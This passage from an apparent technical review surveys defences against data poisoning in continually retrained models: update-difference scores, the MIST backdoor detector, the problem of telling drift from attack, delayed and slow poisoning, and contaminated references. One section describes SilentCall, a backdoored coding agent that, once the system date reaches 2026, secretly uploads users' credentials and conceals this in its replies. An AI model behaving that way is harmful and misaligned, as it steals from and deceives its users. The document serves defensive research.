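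### Comparing two consecutive updates

If poison has already got into the model, clean data that corrects it can cause as large an update as new poison would. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, address this problem with a score based on the last two updates:

d_t = ‖D¹_t(w_t − w_{t−1}) − D²_t(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})‖.

Here w_t denotes the weights after task t. The matrices D¹_t and D²_t cancel the effect of w_{t−2}, the state before both updates, so the score mainly reflects how far the two tasks' data disagree.

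Suppose a model has a single weight that should be 10, but earlier poison has pushed it to 30. Each week, training moves the weight halfway toward the value that best fits that week's data. The score is the absolute difference between this week's change and half of last week's change.

| Week | Value suggested by the data | Weight after training | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (clean) | 20 | −10 | – |
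| 2 | 10 (clean) | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 (poisoned) | 22.5 | +7.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 (clean) | 16.25 | −6.25 | 10 |

The weight changes most in week 1, although the data are clean. It still changes a lot in week 2, but the score is 0 because the two weeks' data agree. The score jumps in week 3, when the poison arrives. If the owner kept that update, the score would be just as high in week 4, so a high score doesn't show which of the two weeks was poisoned. Hu and Duan therefore discard both updates and return to the model from two steps back. An owner who did this in week 3 would also lose the clean data from week 2.

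The practical version of the check flags an update when its score is at least a chosen multiple of the recent average. Hu and Duan tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. It detected every attack. With the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a model trained without poison. Accuracy was fairly stable even without the defence, so it wouldn't have revealed the CIFAR-100 attack on its own.

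They also prove a guarantee, though for a different threshold. If the attacker poisons K of T tasks, the model's final error is at most proportional to

K² / (εT),

where ε is the allowed probability that the check flags any clean pair of tasks during the whole sequence. Twice as many poisoned tasks would make the bound four times as large, and the learner would need four times as many tasks to bring it back down. As long as K stays fixed, the error approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

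The proof assumes linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and that the same true weights apply to every task. A deployed filter doesn't meet the second assumption if its data drifts. The proof also assumes that the attacker can change only the labels, that the data keeps providing information about every weight, and that the learner uses a particular rule for limiting how far each task moves the model. The threshold in the proof depends on the amount of noise in the data and grows with the square root of the sequence length T, so it is ten times as high for a sequence 100 times as long. The experiments used the average of recent scores instead of this threshold, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

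Hu and Duan also show that some attacks defeat this whole family of learners. If the attacker shifts the data by the same amount in every task, the model settles on the shifted answer just as it would have on the right one. In the example, if every week's data gave a weight of 12, the model's weight would approach 12 and the score would fall to 0.

The matrices can take a lot of memory. For a model with p weights, the exact method stores 3p² + 2p numbers, or about three trillion for a million weights. An approximation that ignores interactions between weights reduces this to a small multiple of p.

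### Simulating clean updates

An owner with enough trusted data can create clean updates in order to measure them. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST, a method developed for backdoors that does this 15 times. Each time, it splits the original training data in half, trains a new model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. The differences between each model before and after fine-tuning show how much a clean update normally changes a model.

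MIST measures these differences inside the network. It runs clean test images through both models and collects the values that the last convolutional layer computes before its activation function. For each predicted class, MIST scales these values to between −1 and 1 and makes a histogram, called a spectrum, for each model. It then computes the distance between the old and new spectra, which gives ten distances for ten classes. For example, if a class's old spectrum had three bins with shares (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and its new one had (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the distance would be √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.14.

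The software then calculates how far these distances are from the averages for clean updates. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal variation in each class and for classes that tend to change together. If the classes varied independently, this would be each class's number of standard deviations from its average, squared and then summed. Ten classes that were each one standard deviation above average would score 10, and at two standard deviations they would score 40. MIST sets the threshold so that, in theory, only one clean update in 1,000 exceeds it, which gives 29.6 for ten classes.

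Pasini and colleagues tested eight kinds of backdoor on four image datasets, with ten poisoned models for each combination and ten clean updates for each dataset. They repeated the test after giving the model one extra round of clean fine-tuning. The table shows the combined results for the eight attacks. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Dataset | First update: backdoors found | First update: clean models flagged | After an extra clean update: backdoors found | After an extra clean update: clean models flagged |
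|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

The paper's table for the second test mislabels some columns, so the figures here follow the order that matches its reported accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89 after the extra update. MIST found slightly more backdoors in the second test, but it flagged six of the 40 clean models, or 15%, when the threshold should have flagged about 0.1%. Pasini and colleagues suggest remeasuring clean updates when new clean data becomes available and leave longer sequences of updates as an open question.

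The theoretical false-alarm rate is not very reliable. It assumes that clean differences follow a bell curve with a known spread, but MIST estimates the spread from only 15 updates. For the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it has to estimate 946 variances and covariances from those updates. The software's standard correction for small samples can't supply the missing information.

The simulated updates also use as much data as the original training. A spam filter's weekly batch is much smaller than its archive, so it should change the model less. Because the score squares the deviations, unusually small changes raise it too, and a small, clean batch might cause a false alarm. Simulating updates of a realistic size would avoid this.

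On the first update, MIST did better than three detectors that look for triggers in a finished model, the best of which had an accuracy of 0.75. Those detectors had no earlier version to compare with, so the result is a reason for owners who have kept one to use it.

### A fair baseline for a fine-tuned agent

For language models, the obvious reference is the base checkpoint, the model before fine-tuning. But the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a difference from it may come from fine-tuning alone. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used a second reference, a model fine-tuned from the same base without the poison.

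The agents in this study complete software tasks by issuing commands. The attacker is whoever trains and publishes the model. The poisoned agent works normally until the system date reaches 2026, then adds a command that uploads the user's credentials. Its reply mentions only the work the user asked for. With the date set to 2026, the agents issued the hidden command in at least 99.6% of test conversations and never mentioned it.

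The benign model is a better baseline than the base model because normal fine-tuning also changes a model's scores. On ordinary requests, the smaller base model (4 billion parameters) chose the intended command 57.3% of the time. Benign fine-tuning raised this to 87.7%, and fine-tuning that included the poison raised it to 88.0%. Nearly all of the 31-point difference between the base and poisoned models therefore came from normal training. On one tool-use benchmark, the larger poisoned models scored 6 to 8 points below their base, but the benign model's score fell by a similar amount.

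The same reasoning applies to weights. Comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a benign model trained in the same way removes much of the effect of legitimate training. Pallakonda and colleagues describe three methods that detect the attack, one of which is an audit of the model's weights. The audit requires the base checkpoint and enough knowledge of the training recipe to produce the benign model, so they consider it practical for model hubs and safety teams but not for ordinary users.

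The benign and poisoned models must also train for the same number of steps. Pallakonda and colleagues started with about 9,000 conversations and made a clean and a poisoned copy of each. They trained the benign model on only the clean copies and the poisoned model on both. If each model goes through its data the same number of times, the poisoned one takes about twice as many gradient steps. Extra steps can move the weights further even when the data is harmless, so an auditor could mistake longer training for poison. To control for this, the auditor can train the benign model for as many steps as the poisoned one, preferably with additional clean conversations, since repeating the old ones may have a different effect.

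The owner of a deployed learner knows the training recipe but usually lacks a clean version of the new batch. They could train the benign model on an older, trusted batch, but the comparison would then also reflect any change between the two batches that is unrelated to poisoning.

Large updates may be harder to audit. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. It never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data therefore doesn't weaken the backdoor, but it does change the weights further, which could make the poison's effect harder to detect.

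For this kind of attack, checking commands may be easier than checking weights. A monitor that examined each command before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But every malicious command in that test was the same, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch different ones.

### After a rollback

A flag on a whole update doesn't identify the examples that caused it, so a rollback discards the batch's clean data along with the poison. Going back two steps instead of one can double the amount of data discarded. In Hu and Duan's experiments, ten of the 100 tasks were poisoned, so ten separate flags, each followed by a two-step rollback, could have led to the loss of up to 20 tasks.

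The harm from discarding a batch depends on what was in it. Hu and Duan's CIFAR-100 model lost little accuracy, probably because it already had good features from earlier training and the remaining tasks were enough to train the final layer. In the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, each task introduces new classes, so a model that skips a task never learns that task's classes. A spam filter that discards a week's mail as training data may miss a new spam campaign until the next update.

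An attacker can also stop the filter from adapting by poisoning every batch, because a strict check will then roll back every update. Hu and Duan acknowledge this problem and, for frequent attacks, propose a different defence that limits the influence of vulnerable features instead of discarding tasks.

The owner can recover some of the honest data by keeping the rejected batch and tracing the poison within it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, developed a way to do this that starts from one input the attack has affected, such as a spam message that the updated filter wrongly delivered. It works as follows:

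1. Estimate how much each training example contributed to the wrong prediction, using the model's gradients.
2. Alter the affected input, for example by blurring or rotating an image, and pair it with a random label.
3. Estimate the contributions again and record how much each one has fallen.
4. Repeat with several different alterations.
5. Mark an example as poisoned if its contribution falls sharply under nearly all of them.
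6. Retrain without the marked examples, or use a faster method to remove their effect.

The alterations break the connection between the poison and the affected input, so the contributions of poisoned examples fall consistently. A clean example's contribution may fall under some alterations but rarely under nearly all. Li and colleagues tested the method on three attacks on image classifiers. Most of the attacks poisoned 0.25% or 1% of the training data. They report that the method removed the effects of poisoning better than the methods they compared it with.

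Finding only some of the poison may not be enough. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which retraining without half of the poisoned examples failed to remove a simple backdoor. Mistakenly discarding some honest examples along with the poison did relatively little harm when they retrained the model from scratch.

The method also needs an affected input, which a flag on the whole update doesn't provide. If the poison is a backdoor, the owner may not see an affected input until the attacker uses the trigger, and the trigger no longer works on the live model after a rollback. An owner who wants to trace the poison later should therefore keep the rejected model as well as its data, and run suspicious new messages through that model offline.

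## Honest change that looks like poisoning

A deployed learner keeps training because its current model is wrong about some of the new data. The examples that correct it usually disagree with it most, and a reference check measures this disagreement. So even before looking at any experiment, there is reason to doubt the fourth premise, that honest data moves the model less than harmful data does.

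### Why honest data disagrees with an older model

Suppose the mail provider adds a new class for delivery notices. The validated model has no output for that class, so it effectively gives the new label zero probability. A strict check rejects every delivery notice, and the learner never learns the class. Weight norms have a similar problem, because the reference has no norm for a new class.

Rare groups cause a milder version of this problem. If only a few of the filter's users write in Welsh, the validated model has seen little Welsh mail, so its predictions about that mail are unreliable. The same happens in federated learning when one participant's data is unlike everyone else's. *FedGuard* (2025) lists very uneven data among the conditions in which current defences struggle.

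When data changes with the seasons, an older reference can fit better than a recent one. December's shopping mail may look unusual when compared against a filter validated in July, but it would not when compared against last December's model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, calls this recurring drift. An owner could keep one reference per season, but last December's model would lack everything the filter has learned since.

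Corrected labels may be the hardest case. With its threshold of 10%, the rule from Collinge and colleagues rejects any correction to the old model's most confident mistakes, those it was more than 90% sure of.

Memorization Discrepancy ignores labels, so it doesn't have this problem when the correction arrives. But once the current model has learned the correction, its outputs on similar messages differ from the earlier model's, so honest examples of whatever the filter learned most recently get high scores.

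Some honest changes cannot be distinguished from an attack by looking at the data alone. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) separates virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. For example, if the provider decides that a certain kind of promotion no longer counts as spam, users will start reporting familiar messages as "not spam". An attacker's false reports could look exactly the same. The provider can tell them apart only with other information, such as who sent the reports or that the policy changed.

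### How a strict check freezes a learner

Suppose honest change moves the best value of some weight by 1 unit a day, and the learner fits each day's data fully. The check rejects any update that moves the weight more than 3 units from its value in the last accepted model. Normally each update moves the weight by 1 unit and passes, and the updated model becomes the new reference.

Then a product launch moves the best value by 4 units in one day. The check rejects the update and keeps the old reference. Fitting the next day's data would take a move of 5 units from that reference, and the day after that, 6. The check rejects every later update too, although nothing unusual has happened since the launch. A learner that took smaller steps could reach the new value gradually, but an attacker could also use small steps to get past the check.

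Korycki and Krawczyk make the general point that a learner can't adapt if it treats every new distribution as corrupt.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a check that rarely flags clean data will produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million examples, or 1,000, are poisoned. A check that catches 95% of poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean data will flag 950 poisoned examples and 49,950 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of poison.

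| Share of poison | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |

Many poisoning experiments poison 5% or 10% of the data, so a far larger share of their flags are correct than an owner should expect. For half the flags to be correct at 0.1% poison, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. The correction method from Zhu and colleagues flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, only about one flag in 280 would be correct, even if the method caught every poisoned example in the million.

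Discarding everything flagged may still be worthwhile, since it removes 95% of the poison and about 5% of the clean examples. But the lost clean examples aren't a random sample. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are in Welsh and the check flags 60% of them. That accounts for only 6,000 of the 49,950 false alarms, so the overall false alarm rate can still be 5% while the filter loses most of its Welsh training data.

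If the owner screens whole updates, one a day, with a false-positive rate of 5%, they reject about 18 good updates a year. If there are two real attacks in that year, roughly nine flags in ten are false, and staff may get used to overriding them. The false alarms will probably cluster. A product launch can cause several in a row, just when the model most needs updating.

### Experiments that compare drift with attack

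Zhu and colleagues tested whether Memorization Discrepancy can distinguish unfamiliar data from poisoned data. They took a model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles and scored three sets of images: ordinary CIFAR-10 images, poisoned ones, and house numbers from SVHN. They acknowledge that unfamiliar images may also score high. But as they moved the reference model further back in training, the poisoned images' scores changed more than the house numbers' scores.

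This suggests that an owner could score each example against several references of different ages and check how quickly the score rises. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested this, because their defence uses a single fixed reference. They show the comparison only as a plot, without error rates. House numbers are also an odd stand-in for drift, since a classifier of animals and vehicles wouldn't need to recognise them. Zhu and colleagues say that such images are easier to remove because they look so different, but the owner of a deployed learner often needs to keep unfamiliar data.

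Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) used more realistic drift in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers to separate normal network traffic from malware traffic, leaving one application, such as Gmail, out of training and treating its traffic as drift. They also planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to 5% of the harmless training samples.

The test adds noise to an input by replacing its most important features with values from malicious traffic. If the input contains a trigger, the noise should damage the trigger and sharply change the model's output. With 100 features replaced, the model's score for "malicious" changed by about 225% for triggered samples, 150% for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, and between 25% and 75% for familiar clean traffic.

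Poison stood out, but drift was closer to poison than to most of the familiar data. The best thresholds were between 140% and 160%. If these thresholds apply at the same noise level, they are close to the Gmail average, so the method would flag many honest Gmail samples. When the researchers left out Tinba, a malicious program, its traffic looked much like the familiar traffic and was easier to separate from poison.

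DUBIOUS, an earlier detector of triggered inputs, was wrong 32% of the time on familiar traffic, mostly because it flagged harmless samples, and 72% of the time on Gmail traffic. On Android apps, CADE, a drift detector that measures how far a new sample lies from the known classes, couldn't separate drift from poison.

The noise test works by disturbing a backdoor the model already has. This limits its use for screening training data, because a clean model hasn't yet learned the pattern in the first poisoned samples it receives. The test also doesn't use an earlier model, so it doesn't show whether a reference check would do better.

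Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector meant to ignore attacks. A small neural network learns to reconstruct recent data, and the detector signals drift when the trend in the network's reconstruction errors changes. To resist poison, the network gives less weight to extreme examples and switches off inputs that look like noise. Both measures probably also reduce the influence of rare honest examples.

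They compared the new detector with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, each with at least a million examples. In one test they gave random false labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. In another they injected up to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each, at most 2.5% of a stream. With enough of these patterns, the classifiers that relied on standard detectors did worse than random guessing. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both tests, and also when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. Only the rankings are usable, because the robustness scores in the paper's tables are reversed relative to its formula.

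Korycki and Krawczyk's result has limited generality. They assume that real drift grows and lasts, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small part of the data, and the patterns they injected were short. The detector may have learned only to tell brief changes from lasting ones. A persistent attacker, or an honest change that lasts only a week, would be a harder test.

More recent work hasn't made ordinary drift alarms any more informative. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard drift detector on traffic from internet-connected devices while poisoning the data. Only a small fraction of the alarms coincided with the poisoning, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of an attack.

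### Moving thresholds and human review

The easiest remedy is a threshold that moves with time, such as the rising line that Zhu and colleagues use or a multiple of the recent average score. Both tolerate gradual change and react to sudden change. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) similarly treats an abrupt jump in loss as a sign of poisoning. But honest change can also be abrupt, as when a sensor breaks.

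A moving threshold can also become too lenient after an honest jump. Suppose the last five updates each scored 1 and the owner flags anything above twice their average, so the threshold is 2. An update after a product launch scores 6, and the owner reviews and accepts it. The average is now 2 and the threshold is 4, so an attack that scores 3 will pass. The owner can avoid this by leaving reviewed exceptions out of the average, but then the next few updates after a real change may be flagged too.

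Gradual change isn't always safe to ignore either. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that a data stream can change without setting off common drift detectors, and gives the conditions under which this happens.

Human reviewers can use information that isn't in the data, such as a change of policy, but reviewing the 50,900 flags in the base-rate example at one minute each would take one person about 21 working weeks. A random sample of 100 flags would contain about two poisoned examples on average, with roughly a 15% chance of containing none. Grouping the flags by sender or wording first would probably help more than reading them one by one.

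Security teams often fix the number of samples they review instead of the threshold. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) model a team that inspects the 500 samples that have drifted most in a month, out of 6,212 in one of their two datasets. This keeps the workload steady, but when there is a lot of honest drift, the poisoned samples may not be among those reviewed. An attacker can also fill the list with decoys. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this uses up the labelling budget even if the experts recognise every fake.

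Reviewing samples can even let poison into the training set. In the system Yang and colleagues study, the samples that have drifted most go into the next training set after someone checks their labels. An attacker can therefore plant a clean-label backdoor by submitting harmless programs that contain a trigger.

Poisoning helped the attacker only modestly in these tests. About 72% of Android malware with a 50-feature trigger passed as harmless even without poisoning, because the trigger itself misled the classifier. After 4,000 poisoned apps entered the training set, this rose to about 87%. With larger triggers, malware nearly always passed with or without poisoning. Adding more poison sometimes hurt the attack, because the retrained drift detector began to treat samples with the trigger as unusual and sent them to the analysts.

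### Quarantine and fresh verified data

An owner who can't tell whether a flagged batch is honest can quarantine it, which means storing it without training on it until more evidence arrives. Standard drift detectors do something similar. When they reach a warning level, they start saving recent examples and train a second model on them in the background. If the change continues, the second model replaces the first.

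Persistence alone is a poor reason to release quarantined data, since an attacker can keep sending poisoned mail. Evidence that the attacker doesn't control is better. If the new kind of mail comes from thousands of established accounts, or a business customer confirms that it launched a product, the change is more likely to be honest. While examples of a genuine new spam campaign are in quarantine, the filter can't learn from them and keeps delivering the spam.

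A small verified sample of current data can shorten the wait. The owner picks some of this week's messages, has someone check their labels carefully, and keeps them out of training. The owner can test the whole quarantined batch as RONI tests a single message, using the sample for validation. If the batch reflects a real change, the model trained on it should do better on the sample. An old test set can't show this because it predates the change. This is probably the best of the remedies, except against backdoors, because it measures whether the update helps with current data instead of how much the model has changed.

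The sample has to be large enough. With 500 messages and an accuracy of 92%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point fall could easily be chance. Comparing the two models message by message can detect smaller changes. But a group that makes up 1% of the mail would contribute only about five messages to a random sample of this size, so the owner should deliberately include more messages from rare groups and new classes.

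Someone also has to renew the sample as the data drifts, without letting the attacker influence what goes into it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) avoids this work by using synthetic data designed to bring out the difference between honest and malicious models. This data isn't meant to match the participants' real data, so it can't replace current examples for checking whether a change is real.

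## Slow and delayed poisoning, and poisoned references

In most of the experiments so far, the poison did its damage soon after it arrived, and the reference was saved before the attack began. A patient attacker can instead send poison that does no visible harm until later, move the model in steps small enough to escape detection, or start before the owner saves the reference.

### Poison that waits for a later batch

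Training on one clean batch normally makes a model slightly better on other clean data too. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang et al., 2021) describes an attack that reverses this. For a while, the attacker sends poison that barely affects accuracy but makes the model very sensitive to one later batch. A single training step on that batch then makes accuracy collapse, even if the batch is clean. The attack takes effect during training, unlike a backdoor, which an attacker triggers with a live input.

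In the main test, an image classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 data for 40 epochs. The attacker then interfered with the next two epochs (1,000 updates), after which accuracy was 82.09%. One more update, on a clean batch, cut accuracy to 27.66%. An ordinary attack, which used one poisoned batch and no preparation, cut it from 83.38% to 72.07%. At most 2/42 of the training data, or about 4.8%, was poisoned during the two epochs of preparation.

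Because the final batch was clean, inspecting its contents could not have flagged it. A test like RONI, which trains with and without the new data, could have detected the damage, but the owner would then have discarded the clean batch and kept the poisoned data.

The prepared model might also pass the owner's acceptance test, since its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than before the attack. It could then become the new reference. If the owner rolled back to it after the collapse and retrained on the same batch, accuracy would collapse again. The owner would need a checkpoint from before the preparation, but it is hard to tell from the accuracy record when that began.

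The collapse to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the numerical updates that participants send to the server, so it is not typical of what someone could do by submitting data. Changing the update from one participant in 100 would have been enough, because the server limited the size of the combined update but not the size of each participant's update.

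When the attacker could make only small changes to images, the clean batch lowered accuracy from 80.90% to 76.94%. Another version lowered it from 78.39% to 70.17%, but that required changing a setting in the training software, which someone who only sends data can't do. Larger changes to the images and a poisoned final batch lowered accuracy by about 11 points without any change to the software.

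The attacker also has to know the model's current weights and the final batch in advance. In federated learning, the server shares the weights with participants. A spammer would find the weights much harder to get, but could send the final batch themselves.

### How detectors and clipping fared

Pang and colleagues tried four anomaly detectors that compare an image's features with those of training images the model had classified correctly. These detectors scored images from the preparation phase as more normal than images from an ordinary attack. The results appear only as plots of average scores, so they don't show how many poisoned images a threshold would catch. Zhu and colleagues designed Memorization Discrepancy, which compares the outputs of an earlier and a current model, to detect attacks with a preparation phase.

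Gradient clipping worked better if the limit was strict. The table shows accuracy after the final batch in the federated simulation.

| Limit on the size of an update | Ordinary attack | Delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

Even a moderate limit on update size stops the ordinary attack, which needs one large update, but the delayed attack does its damage with smaller ones. At the strictest limit, a more aggressive version still reduced accuracy to 76.55%. Pang and colleagues also found that clipping slows training on clean data.

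An owner who tests every update before release would at least stop the collapsed model from reaching users. A learner that updates continuously has no test before each update takes effect, and monitoring its accuracy would reveal the collapse only after the damage.

### Small steps and a moving reference

An attacker can poison a model gradually, without causing a sudden collapse. Each poisoned update passes the check, and the updated model becomes the next reference, so later updates are compared with a model that is already poisoned.

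Suppose a check rejects any update that leaves a weight more than 3 units from its value in the reference. Normal drift moves the weight by 0.5 units a week, while an attacker moves it by 2. The table shows the distances the check would measure if the owner applied every update, including the rejected ones.

| Week | Attack, compared with last week's model | Attack, compared with the original model | Honest drift, compared with the original model |
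|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 (flag) | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 (flag) | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 (flag) | 3.5 (flag) |

If the owner refreshes the reference every week, the detector never flags the attack, and after a year the weight has moved 104 units. With a fixed reference, the detector flags the attack in week 2, and the attacker can never move the weight more than 3 units. But the detector also flags legitimate drift in week 7, and from then on the learner can't adapt to it.

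The owner could compromise by refreshing the reference every four weeks. The attacker could then move the weight by at most 3 units in four weeks, or 0.75 a week, while honest drift would move it only 2 units in that time and would pass the check. Refreshing every six weeks would limit the attacker to 0.5 units a week, the same rate as honest drift, so any longer interval would block honest drift too. This kind of check can slow an attacker to about the speed of honest change, but it can't stop them.

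A weekly limit of 0.75 units would slow the attacker as much as a four-week reference does, but honest updates vary from week to week, and one could easily exceed it. Over four weeks, this random variation partly cancels out, while the attacker's steps add up.

### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the limits of a slow attack on a very simple learner. Their detector turns each request to a web server into a list of numbers. It keeps the average of past requests, called the centre, and flags any request farther from the centre than a fixed radius. Each request that passes moves the centre 1/n of the way toward itself, so the influence of older requests fades more slowly when n is larger.

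The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. They send requests that lie just inside the radius, in the direction of the malicious one. Each one moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so i requests move it by i/n radii. Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker can't do better than this.

If the detector never forgets, so that all past requests count equally, each new one matters less than the one before. The centre then moves by at most

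ln(1 + i/n)

radii, where n is the number of requests the detector started with. The table shows how many requests an attacker needs when n is 1,000.

| Distance the centre must move | Detector that forgets | Detector that never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

If a detector keeps all its past data, a long attack takes much more effort, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov tried to avoid this slowdown with a version that stores 250 requests and replaces the stored request most similar to each new one. The attack still progressed at a steady rate. On real web traffic, the attacker could get any one of 20 exploits accepted by replacing a number of requests equal to at most 35% of the number the detector started with.

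### The attacker's share of the data

Those results assume that all new requests come from the attacker. In practice, honest requests pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic and the centre has moved D radii from where it started. The average push from the attacker is proportional to ν, and the average pull from honest requests is proportional to (1 − ν)D. The two balance when

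D = ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. This limit rises to 0.18 radii with 15% of the traffic and to a full radius with half.

This formula gives the share of traffic an attacker needs for a given exploit. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the detector's boundary, so an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, the simulated attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

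The balance breaks down if the detector starts rejecting honest requests. As the centre moves, some honest requests on the far side fall outside the radius, and once the detector rejects them they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false positives. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest requests, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The average distance is then at most

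(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

When ν is 15% and α is 0.5%, the limit is 0.182 radii. It would be 0.176 if the detector accepted every honest request, so a strict cap preserves nearly all of the protection.

To apply the cap, the owner has to measure false positives on honest data. The experiments measured them on 500 requests kept out of training. For a live system, Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only once there is enough for a reliable estimate.

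The proof assumes that honest requests stay centred on the same point. If they drift, they pull the centre toward a new point, and the safe state becomes out of date. The limit also helps only if the owner can keep ν small, which is another reason to cap the number of examples per user, as Bursztein recommends.

### A slow attack that causes few false alarms

An attacker may also be able to move the reference without raising the false-positive rate. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied face recognition systems that add new samples to a user's stored template after successful logins, to keep up with changes such as ageing or a beard. The attacker gets the system to accept a series of disguised samples that gradually become more like the attacker's own face, until it accepts the attacker without a disguise.

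The researchers simulated this on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. Against systems that compare a face with the centre of the template, attackers who knew the recognition network succeeded within ten attempts in 77% to 97% of cases. When attackers had to work from a different network, about 15% of attacks succeeded.

The victims' own logins failed hardly more often than before, because the systems kept old samples and the template still matched the victim. A cap on false positives would therefore have done little. In earlier experiments by others, the system discarded old samples, which gradually removed the victim from the template. False rejections rose above 40% after five poisoned samples, making the attack much easier to notice. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, a 2020 study of anomaly detectors that retrain online, the attacker looks for poison that hides a chosen attack without triggering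 false alarms on clean data.

Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of updates. Poisoned samples all lie toward the attacker's face, so the angle between consecutive updates is small. This check caught over 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time.

Honest changes can also have a consistent direction. The researchers tested the check on series of samples that shared a feature, such as a beard. They set the threshold so that the check missed poison at the same rate as it flagged honest updates. That rate was between 4% and 8% for age, pose and facial hair, and between 11% and 15% for glasses. Checking direction therefore works best when honest changes have no steady trend, but the honest drift in the weekly example has one.

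### When the reference already contains the poison

Suppose the spam filter learned its backdoor before the owner saved the reference. The filter passed the acceptance test because no test message contained the odd phrase. It now assigns a 2% spam probability to spam containing the phrase.

If the attacker sends another such message labelled "not spam", its probability score is only 0.02, so it enters training. If a user correctly reports such a message as spam, the score is 0.98, so the check rejects the report. The reference therefore helps preserve the backdoor.

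Comparing the two models' outputs doesn't help either, because the reference and the current model both classify the triggered message as legitimate. If clean data began to remove the backdoor, their outputs on that message would start to differ, and the improvement would look suspicious. Rolling back to the reference would then restore the backdoor.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a contaminated reference set affects five defences that rely on clean examples. Han and colleagues cite these tests. The table gives the results.

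| What the defence does | What the figures measure | Bad examples in the set | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned images | share found | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| Recognises backdoored models | AUC | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Removes a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | how often the backdoor works | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| Removes a backdoor (I-BAU) | how often the backdoor works | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
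| Trains despite false labels | accuracy | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, less than 1% poison badly weakened all five defences, but in this table only I-BAU had a set with less than 1%. The last defence was fairly robust, because even with 20 of 100 examples mislabelled it did much better than the 70% accuracy obtained with no defence.

Other methods lose accuracy more gradually. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a detector whose AUC was 0.984 with a clean trusted set, 0.979 when 1% of the set was examples of the backdoor being detected, and 0.931 when 5% was. Another variant's AUC fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Examples of a different backdoor in 1% of the set made no difference. The test covered only one kind of attack on one CIFAR-10 model.

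The results with the same backdoor are more relevant to a deployed learner, because a reference and a later model from the same learner are likely to share any backdoor.

### Keeping references of different ages

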